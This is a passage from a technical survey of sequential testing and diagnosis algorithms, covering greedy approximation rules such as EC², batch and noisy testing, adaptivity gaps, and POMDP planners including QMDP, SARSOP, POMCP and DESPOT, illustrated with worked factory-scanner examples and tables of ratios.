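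The paper gave EC² a ratio of 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1, where p_min is again the smallest prior probability, but the proof relied on Golovin and Krause's flawed theorem. Al-Thani and colleagues' theorem can replace it. Their theorem requires that the tester can compute the weight cut from the results alone, which is true for EC². Since the lightest link weighs at least p_min², the ratio is at most 4(1 + 2 ln(1/p_min)), which is 65 for the 2,048 hypotheses in the diagnosis example.

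This ratio grows when one hypothesis is extremely improbable. *Adaptive Submodular Ranking and Routing* (Navidi, Kambadur and Nagarajan, 2016) removes the dependence on probabilities by scoring each test with the sum of two terms, divided by the test's cost. The first term is the total probability of the hypotheses outside the largest group that shares a result. The second measures, for each hypothesis, the share of the remaining work of confirming it that the test would do if that hypothesis were true. With this score, the ratio grows as ln m for m hypotheses, whatever the costs and probabilities, and no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on that rate unless P = NP.

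EC² needs little computing time per hypothesis. The diagnosis example has about two million links, but a program can compute their total weight from the class probabilities, because the sum of the products over all pairs of classes is half the difference between the square of the total probability and the sum of the squared class probabilities. Noise is a bigger problem, because the number of copies can be huge and p_min becomes the probability of the rarest copy.

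The guarantee also compares EC² only with policies that always reach the decision the tester would make after running every test. Under such a policy, a factory with 40 scanners would have to keep testing as long as the unused scanners could reverse the decision, however unlikely that was. The guarantee does not cover a tester who stops earlier and accepts a small risk of reaching a different decision.

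### A shortcut, and a trial on people

When there are too many copies to list, the 2010 paper proposes a shortcut called EffECXtive. It uses only the current probabilities of the hypotheses and picks the test that most increases the expected sum of their squares. This takes one Bayesian update per possible outcome. However, it does not account for the value of complementary tests, so testing one of the two coin tosses scores zero, as it does under information gain. The paper's theorems cover EC² but not EffECXtive.

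In the simulated trial of four economic theories of how people choose between gambles, EffECXtive identified the right theory significantly more often than information gain did. When the parameters of the theories were uncertain, information gain did slightly better than EffECXtive.

The researchers then tried EffECXtive on 11 people. Each person made 30 choices between pairs of gambles with payoffs of −10, 0 or 10 dollars, and EffECXtive selected each pair based on earlier answers. One choice, picked at random, counted for real money. Expected value theory, in which people choose the gamble with the higher average payoff, best fitted seven people. Prospect theory, which allows for a stronger dislike of losses, best fitted two, and the other two theories best fitted one each. The trial shows that the method can run in real time, but not that the classifications were right, because nobody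 knew any participant's true theory, and no participant faced tests chosen by a rival rule.

### Greedy batches with a final sweep

For a series system whose tests can run in batches, the greedy rule fails because it ignores the value of finishing. Harris and colleagues fix this with a calculation that the factory can do before testing starts:

1. Apply the greedy rule until it has placed every test in a batch, which gives an ordered list of batches.
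2. For every point in the list, including the start, write down the plan that follows the list up to that point and then runs all remaining tests together.
3. Compute the expected cost of each plan and keep the cheapest.

For the laboratory with 100 tests and a maximum charge of 10 per batch, the plans compare as follows:

| Single tests before the final batch | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 |
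| 1 | 8.50 |
| 2 | 8.31 |
| 3 | 8.56 |
| 10 | 12.30 |
| 100 (the plain greedy rule) | 58.5 |

The laboratory should run two single tests and then everything else at once.

The truncated rule has an approximation ratio of 4ρ + γ. In the greedy step, a program finds a batch whose ratio of cost to failure probability is at most ρ times the lowest available. For a given set of tests, it finds batches that cost at most γ times the minimum. If the program solves both problems exactly, ρ and γ are 1 and the approximation ratio is 5. The 4 comes from min-sum set cover, for which the greedy rule has an approximation ratio of 4.

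Harris and colleagues apply the formula to three cost structures:

- **Tree-shaped costs.** An aircraft mechanic may have to remove a module, and then a smaller module inside it, to reach a component. Two components in the same module share the cost of removing it. The greedy step can be solved almost exactly and the pricing exactly, so the ratio is 5 + ε for any chosen ε above 0.
- **Routing costs.** An inspector travels from site to site, and the cost of a batch is the length of the tour. Both steps are versions of the travelling salesman problem, with ρ = 2 and γ = 1.5, so the ratio is 9.5.
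- **Machine-activation costs.** When any one of several machines can run a given test, pricing a set of tests is a set cover problem with γ = ln n, so the ratio is 4 + ln n.

The method works only for series systems with independent components. For other systems with a fixed setup cost per batch, Ünlüyurt lists an approach that converts any fixed order of single tests into batches and adds at most 0.71 to the order's approximation ratio. For k-out-of-n systems, the resulting ratio is 2.268.

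### Picking tests in groups

With perfect tests, sometimes no single test makes much progress. If 100 diseases are equally likely and each test detects only one, the first test leaves 99 candidates 99% of the time. This makes greedy rules awkward to analyse. Szyfelbein avoids the problem by choosing a group of tests large enough to shrink the list of candidates by a fixed fraction.

The ideal group of tests is the cheapest one whose combined results always leave at most half of the m candidates. Finding it is too hard in general, so the algorithm counts the pairs of candidates a group separates, meaning pairs for which at least one test in the group gives different results. Any group that halves the list must separate at least m²/4 pairs. A standard algorithm finds a group within a given budget that separates at least 63% as many pairs as the best group for that budget. The algorithm tries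 different budgets and keeps the group from the lowest budget that separates at least 63% of m²/4 pairs. That group costs no more than the ideal one, but it may leave up to 83% of the candidates instead of 50%.

For the 100 diseases, the ideal group has 50 tests. The algorithm must separate 1,580 pairs of diseases, which takes 18 tests and leaves at most 82 candidates. The doctor runs these tests one at a time, stops as soon as few enough candidates remain, and then computes a new group.

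The guarantee follows from comparing one round with the best possible tree. One path through that tree starts at the top and always follows the branch with more candidates until at most half remain. The tests on this path form a group that halves the list, so the ideal group costs no more than they do. The path costs no more than the tree's worst case, so each round costs at most the optimal worst-case cost. Shrinking m candidates to one by a factor of 0.83 per round takes about 3.65 log₂ m rounds, which gives the ratio for the worst case. At least half of the candidates pass through every test on the path, so the path costs at most twice the optimal average, which doubles the ratio to 7.3 log₂ m for the average cost.

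The proof allows tests to have any costs but requires equally likely hypotheses. Algorithms that target only one goal can achieve better ratios, such as about 4 ln m, or 2.8 log₂ m, for the average. Szyfelbein reports that the known way of combining two such algorithms cannot beat both of the new ratios at once.

Al-Thani and colleagues guard against expensive cases in another way, by bounding the average squared cost. Suppose one policy costs 1 with probability 0.999 and 1,000 otherwise, while another always costs 10. The first has the lower average cost, about 2, but its average squared cost is about 1,001, compared with 100 for the second. They prove that the ordinary greedy rule keeps the average squared cost within 27(1 + ln(Q/η))² times the lowest possible, with Q and η defined as before. The same greedy policy satisfies both this bound and the one on average cost, so the tester does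 not have to choose between the two goals in advance.

### Noisy tests that can be run once

*Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes* extends decision trees to tests with persistent noise. In its model, a table lists each test's result under each hypothesis as positive, negative or random. For example, a poison might always cause one symptom, never cause another and cause a third in half of its victims. The tester knows which entries are random but not how they will turn out.

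The tester must identify the hypothesis with certainty, so the paper assumes that for every two hypotheses, some test is always positive for one and always negative for the other. Let c be the largest number of tests with random outcomes under any one hypothesis, and r the largest number of hypotheses under which any one test has a random outcome. The approximation ratio of the paper's algorithms grows as min(c, r) + ln m.

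The c in this formula comes from the copies. A hypothesis with c random results has 2^c copies, so there are at most m × 2^c copies in total, and the logarithm of that number is ln m + 0.69c. Listing them all would be far too slow for c = 40, so the algorithm scores tests without a list. A second algorithm gives the bound with r. If c or r is at most about ln m, the combined ratio is the best possible up to a constant factor.

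A good guarantee is also possible when almost every entry in the table is random. Suppose there are 10,000 hypotheses and each test has a fixed result for at most 100 of them. One test can rule out at most 100 hypotheses, so every policy needs at least 100 tests. The tester can therefore check a few of the most probable hypotheses directly between greedy choices without adding many tests relative to that minimum. The resulting ratio again grows as ln m, provided that no test has more than about √m fixed results. Tables between these extremes have only the min(c, r) guarantee, which can be very weak.

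On toxin data and a classifier-learning problem, the adaptive algorithm typically came within 20% of a lower bound on the cost of any policy, and a fixed-order version came within 50%. But the factory's scanner violates the model's assumption because it can flag or clear both good and faulty parts, so the tester can never be certain whether a part is faulty.

### Noisy tests that can be repeated

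If errors are independent between runs, the tester can repeat tests and accept a small probability of error, δ. Gan, Jia and Li (2021) give algorithms for this case in *Greedy Approximation Algorithms for Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*. They measure the strength of a test by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which one result raises the logarithm of the odds for the true hypothesis against a rival. They assume that this divergence is either zero or at least s for every test and every pair of hypotheses.

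The fixed-order algorithm, Rank and Boost, orders the tests greedily by how much evidence they are expected to provide. For each hypothesis, it adds up the expected evidence against every rival, but caps the amount per rival so that a lot of evidence against one cannot make up for a lack of evidence against another. It then repeats each test several times in a row. Each hypothesis has a scheduled checkpoint, by which the sequence should have separated it from all its rivals. The tester stops at a checkpoint if the results favour that hypothesis over every rival by a large enough factor.

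Gan and colleagues also give an algorithm that adapts the choice of tests. Its approximation ratio grows as ln(m/δ) × ln m / s. The number of available tests does not appear in the formula, and this matters in their main application, cancer detection from blood samples, which has tens of hypotheses but billions of possible tests. On synthetic and DNA mutation data, their algorithms did much better than earlier heuristics.

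The ratio is large. For 100 hypotheses and an error probability of 1%, the formula gives 37 if every test is as informative as the factory's scanner (s = 1.15), and 520 if the tests resemble the coin that lands heads 60% or 40% of the time (s = 0.08). Both figures must still be multiplied by an unspecified constant. The theorem is therefore evidence about how the cost scales, but it is not a reliable way to predict the cost of a particular set of tests.

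### When a fixed order is good enough

A fixed order is easy to write down and lets staff prepare tests in advance. The adaptivity gap is the expected cost of the best fixed order divided by that of the best adaptive policy. The gap is 1 for series systems with independent components and at most 2 for k-out-of-n systems.

The gap between fixed and adaptive policies also stays small when there are more than two classes. Gkenosis and colleagues consider a doctor who assigns patients to low, medium or high risk according to the number of positive tests. The doctor can alternate between two lists, as for k-out-of-n systems. If all tests cost the same, this fixed order costs at most 4 times as much as the best adaptive policy, however many classes there are. If the doctor only wants to know whether the results are all positive, all negative or mixed, the gap is at most 1.618.

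A fixed testing order does worse than an adaptive one when one failure makes other tests useless. Suppose a machine has 100 groups of ten components, each component works with probability 1/2, and the machine works if at least one group has no broken components. An adaptive tester abandons a group at its first broken component and needs about 190 tests on average. A fixed order that takes one component from each group in turn needs about 740, because it keeps testing groups that have already failed until the last few groups are settled. Ünlüyurt reports that, for systems of this kind with equal test costs and components that work with probability 1/2, the gap grows as the logarithm of the number of components.

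If groups can share components, the gap can be very large. For example, a machine might have ten switches that determine which one of 1,024 fuses carries the current, and the machine works if that fuse works. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down, and each fuse works with probability 1/2. An adaptive technician checks the switches and then the one fuse that matters, which takes 11 tests. In a fixed order, that fuse is equally likely to be anywhere among the 1,024, and the technician cannot be certain of the answer before testing it. The best fixed order therefore needs more than 512 tests on average, at least 46 times as many. *Adaptivity Gaps for the Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation Problem* (Hellerstein, Kletenik and colleagues, 2022) studies lower bounds on the gap for such systems. According to Ünlüyurt, the gap for general groups can grow at least as fast as n/log n for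 n components.

The same problem is milder when tests are noisy and can be repeated. Naghshvar and Javidi (2012), in *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing*, study how the cost grows with L, the penalty for a wrong answer. It grows as log L for every type of policy whose cost they determine, but the types accumulate evidence at different rates.

Suppose a factory has one test that is positive for 50% of faulty parts and 1% of good ones, and another that is positive for 50% of good parts and 1% of faulty ones. The first gives evidence faster if the part is faulty, and the second if it is good. An adaptive tester can use whichever test suits the currently more probable hypothesis. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely and L is very large, a tester who mixes the tests in fixed proportions needs about 43% more tests than an adaptive one. Naghshvar and Javidi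 prove that adapting brings no significant gain if the same test is the most informative whatever the current belief.

### Ratios and limits

In the table, m is the number of hypotheses and n is the number of tests. "Order of" means that the source proves a rate of growth without a specific constant. Unless otherwise noted, the lower limits assume P ≠ NP.

| Problem | Best known ratio | Known lower limit |
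|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis, perfect tests, any costs and probabilities | 8(1 + ln m), *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* | Order of ln m |
| The same with equal costs, equal probabilities and two outcomes | 6 × log m / log C, where C is the best average cost, Li and colleagues | Some ratio just above 1 |
| Worst-case and average cost together, equal probabilities | 3.65 log₂ m and 7.3 log₂ m, Szyfelbein | Order of ln m |
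| Class of the hypothesis, perfect tests | Order of ln m, Navidi and colleagues | Order of ln m |
| Any adaptive submodular measure of progress | 4(1 + ln(Q/η)), Al-Thani and colleagues | About ln Q for whole-number progress |
| Persistent noise, no errors allowed | Order of min(c, r) + ln m, *Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes* | Order of ln m |
| Repeatable noise, error probability δ | Order of ln(m/δ) × ln m / s, Gan and colleagues | NP-hard to solve exactly |
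| Series or k-out-of-n system, independent components | 1 (exact) | None |
| Series system, correlated components | 4, Ünlüyurt | 4 |
| Weighted score against one cutoff | 3, Ünlüyurt | NP-hard to solve exactly |
| Score with several classes | 5.83, Ünlüyurt | None; Gkenosis and colleagues left NP-hardness open |
| Series system, batches with a setup cost | Any ratio above 1, Ünlüyurt | NP-hard to solve exactly |
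| Series system, tree-shaped costs | 5 + ε, Harris and colleagues | NP-hard to solve exactly |
| Series system, routing costs | 9.5, Harris and colleagues | NP-hard to solve exactly |
| Series system, machine-activation costs | 4 + ln n, Harris and colleagues | About ln n |

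## General POMDP planners applied to testing

Many testing problems fit none of these special cases. The tester may accept some risk of a wrong decision, as the factory does, or the machine may wear out between tests. General planners work on any POMDP, but most offer weaker guarantees. They differ mainly in how far ahead they look.

### Planning as if the answer were about to appear

The simplest planners solve an easier problem, in which the tester can see the hidden state, and then apply the solution to the current belief. One rule that Spaan describes takes the best action for the most probable state. A factory part with a 0.2 probability of a fault is most probably good, and the best action for a good part is to ship it. The factory would therefore ship every part untested, at an average cost of 20 per part, although scrapping every part would cost an average of only 16. A tester following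 this rule never runs a test, because a tester who could see the state would have no reason to.

QMDP, which Spaan credits to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, uses the whole belief. It averages over the possible states:

```
Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q*(s, a)
```

Here Q*(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s if the tester can see the state from the next step on. For the factory, these costs are:

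| Action | If the part is faulty | If the part is good | At belief b in a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 100 | 0 | 100b |
| Scrap | 0 | 20 | 20(1 − b) |
| Test | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

QMDP assumes that the tester will know the state after one more test and then make the right decision without loss. The only cost of a test is therefore its price, 2.5, and the test's error rates do not appear in the table. The rule keeps testing until the expected loss from deciding falls below 2.5, which happens when the belief in a fault is below 0.025 or above 0.875. The best policy stops sooner. With four tests left, for example, it tests only when the belief is between 0.045 and 0.702.

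The difference matters most after a first clear result. The belief is then 0.030 and shipping has an expected loss of 3.03, so QMDP runs another test at a cost of 2.5, whereas the best policy ships the part. With independent errors and no limit on the number of tests, QMDP runs 2.82 tests per part on average, and its total cost is 7.90. That is 15% above the lowest achievable cost of 6.86, and also more than the 7.70 for testing once and following the result.

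Suppose the factory can also toss a coin for 1, and the result is unrelated to the part. QMDP values the toss at 1 and the scanner at 2.5, so it chooses the toss. The belief stays at 0.2, so QMDP keeps choosing the toss forever. If the scanner's noise is persistent, QMDP also repeats the scan of a flagged part forever. The belief stays at 0.529 however often the scanner flags the part, and the loss from scrapping it, 9.41, stays above the 2.5 that QMDP assigns to another scan.

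In 1994, Cassandra and colleagues noted that policies of this kind take no actions to gain information. The factory's policy does run tests, but only because they delay the decision at low cost. It would choose a free action that did nothing over a test.

QMDP is still useful as a lower bound. Since it assumes free information, its estimate never exceeds the true lowest cost. The bound can be loose: at a belief of 0.2 it gives 2.5, far below 6.86. Planners that search for the best policy often start from a bound like this and tighten it.

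### Keeping vectors only at sampled beliefs

Exact value iteration is slow because it computes the best plan for every possible belief. Point-based methods do so only for a sample. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, give the standard update, called a backup. At each sampled belief it works as follows:

1. For every test and every possible outcome, compute the updated belief and find the stored vector with the lowest cost there.
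2. Build one new vector per test. Its entry for each hidden state is the price of the test plus the average of the chosen vectors' entries for that state, weighted by how likely each outcome is in that state.
3. Compare these vectors with the final decisions and store only the one that costs least at the sampled belief.

The number of stored vectors never exceeds the number of sampled beliefs. With 34 stored vectors and a test with five outcomes, exact value iteration would build more than 45 million combinations, but a backup at one belief needs only 34 × 5 = 170 comparisons.

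For the factory, the planner needs only two sampled beliefs, the initial 0.2 and the 0.529 that follows a flag. It also keeps the vectors for shipping and scrapping, since both decisions are always available.

| Round | Best plan at 0.2 | Cost | Best plan at 0.529 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test once and follow the result | 7.70 | Scrap | 9.41 |
| 2 | The same | 7.70 | Test; scrap after a flag; after a clear, test again and follow the result | 7.49 |
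| 3 | Test; ship after a clear; after a flag, use the plan that round 2 found for 0.529 | 7.05 | The same | 7.49 |

The third round reaches the lowest cost possible with three tests. If the planner continues, the cost at 0.2 settles at 6.86, within 0.01 of the best achievable with any number of tests. The planner never stores more than four vectors, while the exact method needs nine for four tests. The plan in round 2 includes a test at a belief of 0.123, which was not in the sample. The planner can still choose well there because a vector gives a plan's cost at every belief, and the plan it found at 0.2 is also good at 0.123.

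The guarantee for a point-based method depends on how densely it samples. Let δ be the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest sampled one, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Pineau and colleagues prove that

```
error ≤ (Rmax − Rmin) × δ / (1 − γ)²
```

where Rmax and Rmin are the largest and smallest rewards for a single step and γ is the discount factor. A plan's expected cost is linear in the belief, so a plan that is best at one belief can be only slightly worse than the best at a nearby belief. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) limits how much two plans can differ in total, and the other adds up the errors from all the rounds.

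The bound is very loose. If rewards span a range of 100 and γ is 0.95, the error is at most 40,000 × δ, so guaranteeing an error below 1 with two hypotheses would require about 40,000 sampled beliefs. The formula is undefined without a discount factor, but with at most T tests the same argument bounds the error by T × M × δ, where M is the highest cost that any plan can have. For three tests in the factory, guaranteeing an error below 1 this way requires about 320 beliefs, although two were enough to find the best policy.

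The choice of beliefs therefore matters more than their number. Pineau and colleagues find that random beliefs work reasonably well with fewer than about 20 states but poorly with 100 or more, because there are too many possible beliefs to cover. Their better methods start from the initial belief, simulate actions and outcomes, and add beliefs that the tester could reach.

*SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) goes further and aims to sample only the beliefs that the tester would reach by following an optimal policy. Because that policy is unknown in advance, the planner keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value at each sampled belief. It moves down the tree of beliefs by choosing the action with the highest upper bound and the outcome that contributes most to the remaining gap between the bounds, then performs backups along the path. If the lower bound for one action exceeds the upper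 bound for another, it discards the second action and every belief that follows from it. It also discards vectors that are not best near any remaining belief.

If the planner stops when its bounds at the initial belief are 6.7 and 6.9, the tester knows that the policy's expected cost is at most 0.2 above the optimum. This bound is more useful than the general formula because it is specific to the problem at hand.

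Kurniawati and colleagues cite theorems on why it is hard to find the right beliefs. If a small number of balls of a suitable radius covers all reachable beliefs, a planner can find a near-optimal value in time roughly quadratic in that number. If only the beliefs reached by an optimal policy have a small cover, the problem is still NP-hard, but it becomes easy once the cover is given. For example, the best tree for identifying one of 50 diseases with perfect two-outcome tests has 49 tests and 50 endpoints, so it passes through only 99 beliefs. Finding them is the optimal decision tree problem, which is NP-hard.

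### Searching from the current belief

The point-based planners above compute a policy before testing starts, whereas online planners choose one action at a time during testing. Online planners search ahead from the current belief, take the best action they find, observe the outcome and search again. They can therefore ignore results that did not occur, but the part or the patient must wait while they compute each decision.

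POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), from Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a random outcome, reward and next state. It builds a tree whose nodes are histories of actions and outcomes. Each simulation has five steps:

1. Draw a hidden state at random from the current belief.
2. At each history already in the tree, take the action with the highest average reward so far plus a bonus for actions that earlier simulations rarely tried. The bonus is c × √(log N(h) / N(h,a)), where N(h) counts visits to the history, N(h,a) counts how often the simulations took action a there, and c sets the amount of exploration.
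3. Let the simulator draw an outcome, and move to the matching history.
4. On reaching a history that is not in the tree, add it and finish the simulation with a simple fixed rule, such as choosing actions at random. This last part is called a rollout.
5. Update the averages along the path with the total reward.

When planning time runs out, the tester takes the action with the best average simulated return. After observing the real outcome, POMCP keeps the part of the tree below that action and outcome. The simulated states that led to the same outcome become the new belief, so POMCP never has to apply Bayes' rule to the full list of states.

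Silver and Veness prove that the estimated value of each history converges to the optimal value as the number of simulations grows, provided the belief is exact. The average error at a history shrinks in proportion to log N / N, where N is the number of visits to that history. They do not bound how far the chosen action can be from optimal after a fixed number of simulations.

In testing problems, the rollouts can make a test look worse than it is. Suppose a rollout in the factory picks test, ship or scrap with equal probability. It ignores the test results, so it gains nothing from them. Its average cost is 19.25, which is 18 for the random decision plus 1.25 for an average of half a test. The first estimate for running a test is therefore 2.5 + 19.25 = 21.75, which is worse than 20 for shipping and 16 for scrapping. The test begins to look worthwhile only when the tree below it contains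 the right decisions, which takes few simulations in the factory.

The search can take far longer when tests help only in combination. In the earlier example with 1,024 coded diagnoses, 11 of the 1,035 tests together reveal the diagnosis, but none of them alone changes the probability of any diagnosis. A random set of 11 tests is the right one about once in 3 × 10²⁵ tries. Silver and Veness let the user supply a better rollout rule or initial estimates, and report better results with less search when they use simple knowledge of the problem. A tester could use a greedy rule such as EC² for the rollouts, so the search starts from a reasonable policy and tries to improve it.

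*DESPOT* instead limits the search by drawing a fixed number K of scenarios before it begins. A scenario is a starting state together with a list of random numbers that determine every later outcome, so each policy produces exactly one sequence of results in each scenario. The tree contains only branches that at least one scenario follows. With A actions and O outcomes, a tree of depth D has about A^D × K branches instead of (A × O)^D. The saving is large for tests with many possible outcomes, such as a measurement on a fine scale. It is smaller for two-outcome tests, where at a depth of ten K replaces a factor of only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and is itself typically in the hundreds. The factor A^D remains, so a large catalogue of tests is still a problem.

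With persistent noise, a scenario is one of the copies from the earlier sections, meaning a hypothesis together with the result every test would give. DESPOT in effect replaces the full list of copies with a random sample, which creates a risk of overfitting. Nine two-outcome tests can separate up to 512 scenarios, so with 500 scenarios a policy could identify the scenario after nine tests and name the hypothesis without error, even if the tests were pure noise. DESPOT therefore penalizes policies for their size. Its guarantee, unlike POMCP's, covers a finite number of scenarios. With high probability, the chosen policy is close to the best if some small policy is near-optimal, and more scenarios tighten the bound. The guarantee assumes the planner can search the whole tree that the scenarios produce, which is often impossible with many tests.

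### Measured results

Some standard test problems for planners are close to sequential testing. In Rock Sample, a rover knows its position but not which of eight rocks are valuable. Before deciding which rocks to collect, it can take noisy readings that are more accurate from nearby. In underwater navigation, a vehicle knows its position only at the top and bottom edges of the map. Under the best policy, the vehicle takes a diagonal detour to an edge to find its position, then steers past the rocks near the goal. Planners that assume a visible state favor the shorter direct route and often choose the wrong action.

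Kurniawati and colleagues compared SARSOP with HSVI2, an earlier point-based planner, on an ordinary 2008 computer. In the first three rows, both planners reached nearly the same reward.

| Problem | What is hidden | States | SARSOP | HSVI2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping a block with a robot hand | The hand's position relative to the block | 1,253 | 8 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Underwater navigation | The vehicle's position | 2,653 | 72 seconds | 720 seconds |
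| Rock Sample | Which rocks are valuable | 12,545 | 400 seconds | 250 seconds |
| Route with damaged bridges | The robot's position and which bridges still work | 15,517 | Reward of 1.58 million after 90 minutes | Reward of 1.43 million after two hours |

HSVI2 did better on Rock Sample because it skips vector entries that the rover's known position makes irrelevant. Both planners are still limited by the number of states. In Rock Sample, eight rocks give 2⁸ = 256 combinations for each of the 49 grid positions. The earlier machine with 40 components has about 10¹² states, so neither planner could store even one vector for it.

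POMCP avoids this limit because it never lists the states. Silver and Veness ran it on a 10 × 10 game of Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states and report strong play without prior knowledge of the game. Battleship is nearly a pure testing problem, since the ships do not move and each shot uses a turn and returns a hit or a miss. POMCP can still be the wrong choice for much smaller problems, such as Amato and Brunskill's object-recognition problem, which has four states.

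*Non-Myopic Multi-Aspect Sensing with Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Ji, Parr and Carin, gives better evidence about testing, using real measurements of underwater sound. A vehicle had to identify which of five metal shells it was sensing. The shells had nearly the same outer shape but different internal structures, and their echoes depended on the viewing angle. There were 25 hidden states, one for each combination of shell and range of angles. For each measurement, the vehicle could choose how far to move around the shell and which of four frequency bands to use. The reward was −1 for each measurement, −40 for a wrong answer and +10 for a right answer.

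Ji and colleagues computed a policy with point-based value iteration and compared it with a greedy rule. The greedy rule always took four measurements after the first and chose each by its immediate effect on the expected loss. The numbers in brackets are the average number of measurements the point-based policy took after the first.

| What the vehicle could choose | Greedy rule, four measurements | Point-based planner |
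|---|---|---|
| Angle, with the lowest frequency band | 91.94% correct | 91.33% (2.34) |
| Angle, with all frequencies together | 84.67% | 94.61% (4.08) |
| Frequency band, with a fixed change of angle | 90.72% | 94.72% (3.14) |
| Angle and frequency band | 93.50% | 97.17% (2.51) |

In the last row, the planner made fewer than half as many errors as the greedy rule and took 37% fewer measurements. But the greedy rule could not stop early, so the table mixes the benefits of looking ahead and of choosing when to stop. Ji and colleagues separated the two in another comparison, which used all frequencies together. A greedy rule that stopped when no measurement was worth its cost did much better than one that took a fixed number of measurements, and only slightly worse than the planner. Most of the gain on this problem seems to have come from flexible stopping, though the planner's advantage grew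 when wrong answers were penalized more heavily.

The planner needed three hours to compute its policy on the hardware of the time, but then chose measurements almost instantly. The greedy rule needed no preparation and took 0.02 seconds per choice.

Ji and colleagues also found that the best policy depends on what happens after the vehicle gives its answer. If the process ends there, the vehicle keeps measuring a difficult shell until it can give a good enough answer. If a new shell appears after each answer, the vehicle may answer quickly and less accurately on a difficult shell to move on to one that may be easier. When the penalty for wrong answers was low, the vehicle took fewer measurements and made more errors under the second model. A factory testing a queue of parts and a doctor testing a single patient should therefore model the end of testing differently, even if their tests are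 identical.

Point-based planners were still in use in 2026, for example in the work on managing engineering systems mentioned earlier. Better hardware has made all of these planners faster, but none is guaranteed in general to find a near-optimal policy in less than exponential time.

### Observability and decodability

Some conditions on the observations do lead to such a guarantee. One is observability, which Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi introduced in 2022. A POMDP is γ-observable if, for every two beliefs, the difference between the outcome probabilities they predict is at least γ times the difference between the beliefs, where both differences are sums of absolute values. This γ is not the discount factor.

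The factory's scanner flags 90% of faulty parts and 20% of good ones. If two beliefs in a fault differ by 0.1, the predicted probabilities of a flag differ by 0.07, so γ is 0.7. In an observable POMDP, new outcomes quickly correct a wrong starting belief, and a planner can work from a short window of recent actions and outcomes. The running time, as Dobson and colleagues report it, is

```
H × (A × O)^( constant × log(S × H / ε) / γ⁴ )
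```

where H is the horizon, A, O and S are the numbers of actions, outcomes and states, and ε is the allowed loss compared with the best policy. For a fixed γ this is quasipolynomial. Golowich and colleagues also proved that, under the exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm can do much better in general, even for a fixed γ and ε = 0.1.

Observability can hold only if there are at least as many outcomes as states. Suppose a test flags 90% of parts with fault 1, 50% with fault 2 and 10% with fault 3. A tester who is sure of fault 2 expects a flag with probability 0.5, and so does a tester who is split evenly between faults 1 and 3. The two beliefs differ but give the same outcome probabilities, so γ is zero.

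Dobson and colleagues replaced observability with a weaker condition, decodability. A decoder is a rule, possibly random, for guessing the hidden state from a single outcome. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some decoder is correct with probability at least ρ in every state. In the example with three faults, the best decoder chooses fault 1 after a flag with probability 10/19, fault 3 after a clear with probability 10/19, and fault 2 otherwise. It is correct with probability 9/19, or 47%, for every fault. For the factory's scanner, ρ is 9/11, or 0.82. The decoder that achieves this labels one in eleven flagged parts good, which slightly lowers accuracy on faulty parts and raises it on good ones.

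Decodability also covers an earlier case, in which each outcome leaves at most m possible states. A decoder that picks one of those states at random is right with probability at least 1/m. Finding the best ρ is a linear program and so takes polynomial time, but finding the best γ is NP-hard.

Dobson and colleagues' algorithm starts from the idea that a planner who knew the exact state at some recent moment could ignore everything before it. Nobody tells the planner when the decoder is right, so the algorithm treats that moment as another hidden quantity:

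1. It attaches the decoder's guess to every outcome.
2. It describes each outcome as coming from one of two sources. With probability ρ/2, the source is a "reveal", whose guess is always right. Otherwise the outcome comes from a second source, chosen so that the overall probabilities are unchanged. The planner cannot see which source produced an outcome.
3. It looks back over a window of L steps, where L is about (2/ρ) × ln(4H²/ε). The window almost certainly contains a reveal.
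4. For each possible time of the last reveal, it computes the current belief from the actions and outcomes since then.
5. It keeps a probability for each of these times and updates it with every outcome. Older results affect the current belief only through these probabilities.
6. It rounds the probabilities to a grid and runs dynamic programming over all combinations of window and rounded probabilities.

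With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the running time is a polynomial in the size of the input multiplied by

```
( C₁ × A × O × S × H / ε )^( C₂ × log(C₃ × H / ε) / ρ )
```

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants. For a fixed ρ, this is again quasipolynomial. OpenAI's ChatGPT suggested the main proof strategy for a related form of observability, and Dobson and colleagues extended it to decodability and simplified the proofs.

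The algorithm is a theoretical result about how difficulty grows and is impractical to run. For a machine that wears out over 100 periods and passes the factory's scanner in each one, the window is 32 steps long when ε = 0.1. Three actions, two outcomes and two states give 12 combinations per step, or more than 10³⁴ possible windows. Point-based planners can easily handle a two-state problem like this, but they lack the general guarantee.

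### Why the guarantee fails for most testing problems

The guarantee requires that a single outcome reveal a reasonable amount about the whole hidden state, which a test with two outcomes cannot do when there are many hypotheses. The theorem also assumes that outcomes depend only on the state, so applying it to testing requires including the latest test in both the state and the outcome. The outcome then identifies the test, leaving only the hypothesis to be decoded.

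Take one test with O outcomes and n hypotheses. Let K(o|s) be the probability of outcome o under hypothesis s, and let D(s|o) be the probability that the decoder names s after outcome o. Decodability requires, for every hypothesis s,

```
ρ ≤ Σₒ K(o|s) D(s|o)
```

Adding up these n inequalities, and using the fact that K(o|s) is at most 1, gives

```
n × ρ ≤ Σₒ Σₛ K(o|s) D(s|o) ≤ Σₒ Σₛ D(s|o) = O
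```

The last step holds because the decoder's probabilities add up to 1 for each outcome. Therefore ρ is at most O/n, or 2/n for two-outcome tests. With 100 diseases, ρ is at most 0.02 even if every test is perfect. The noisy scanner reaches 0.82 because the factory has only two hypotheses.

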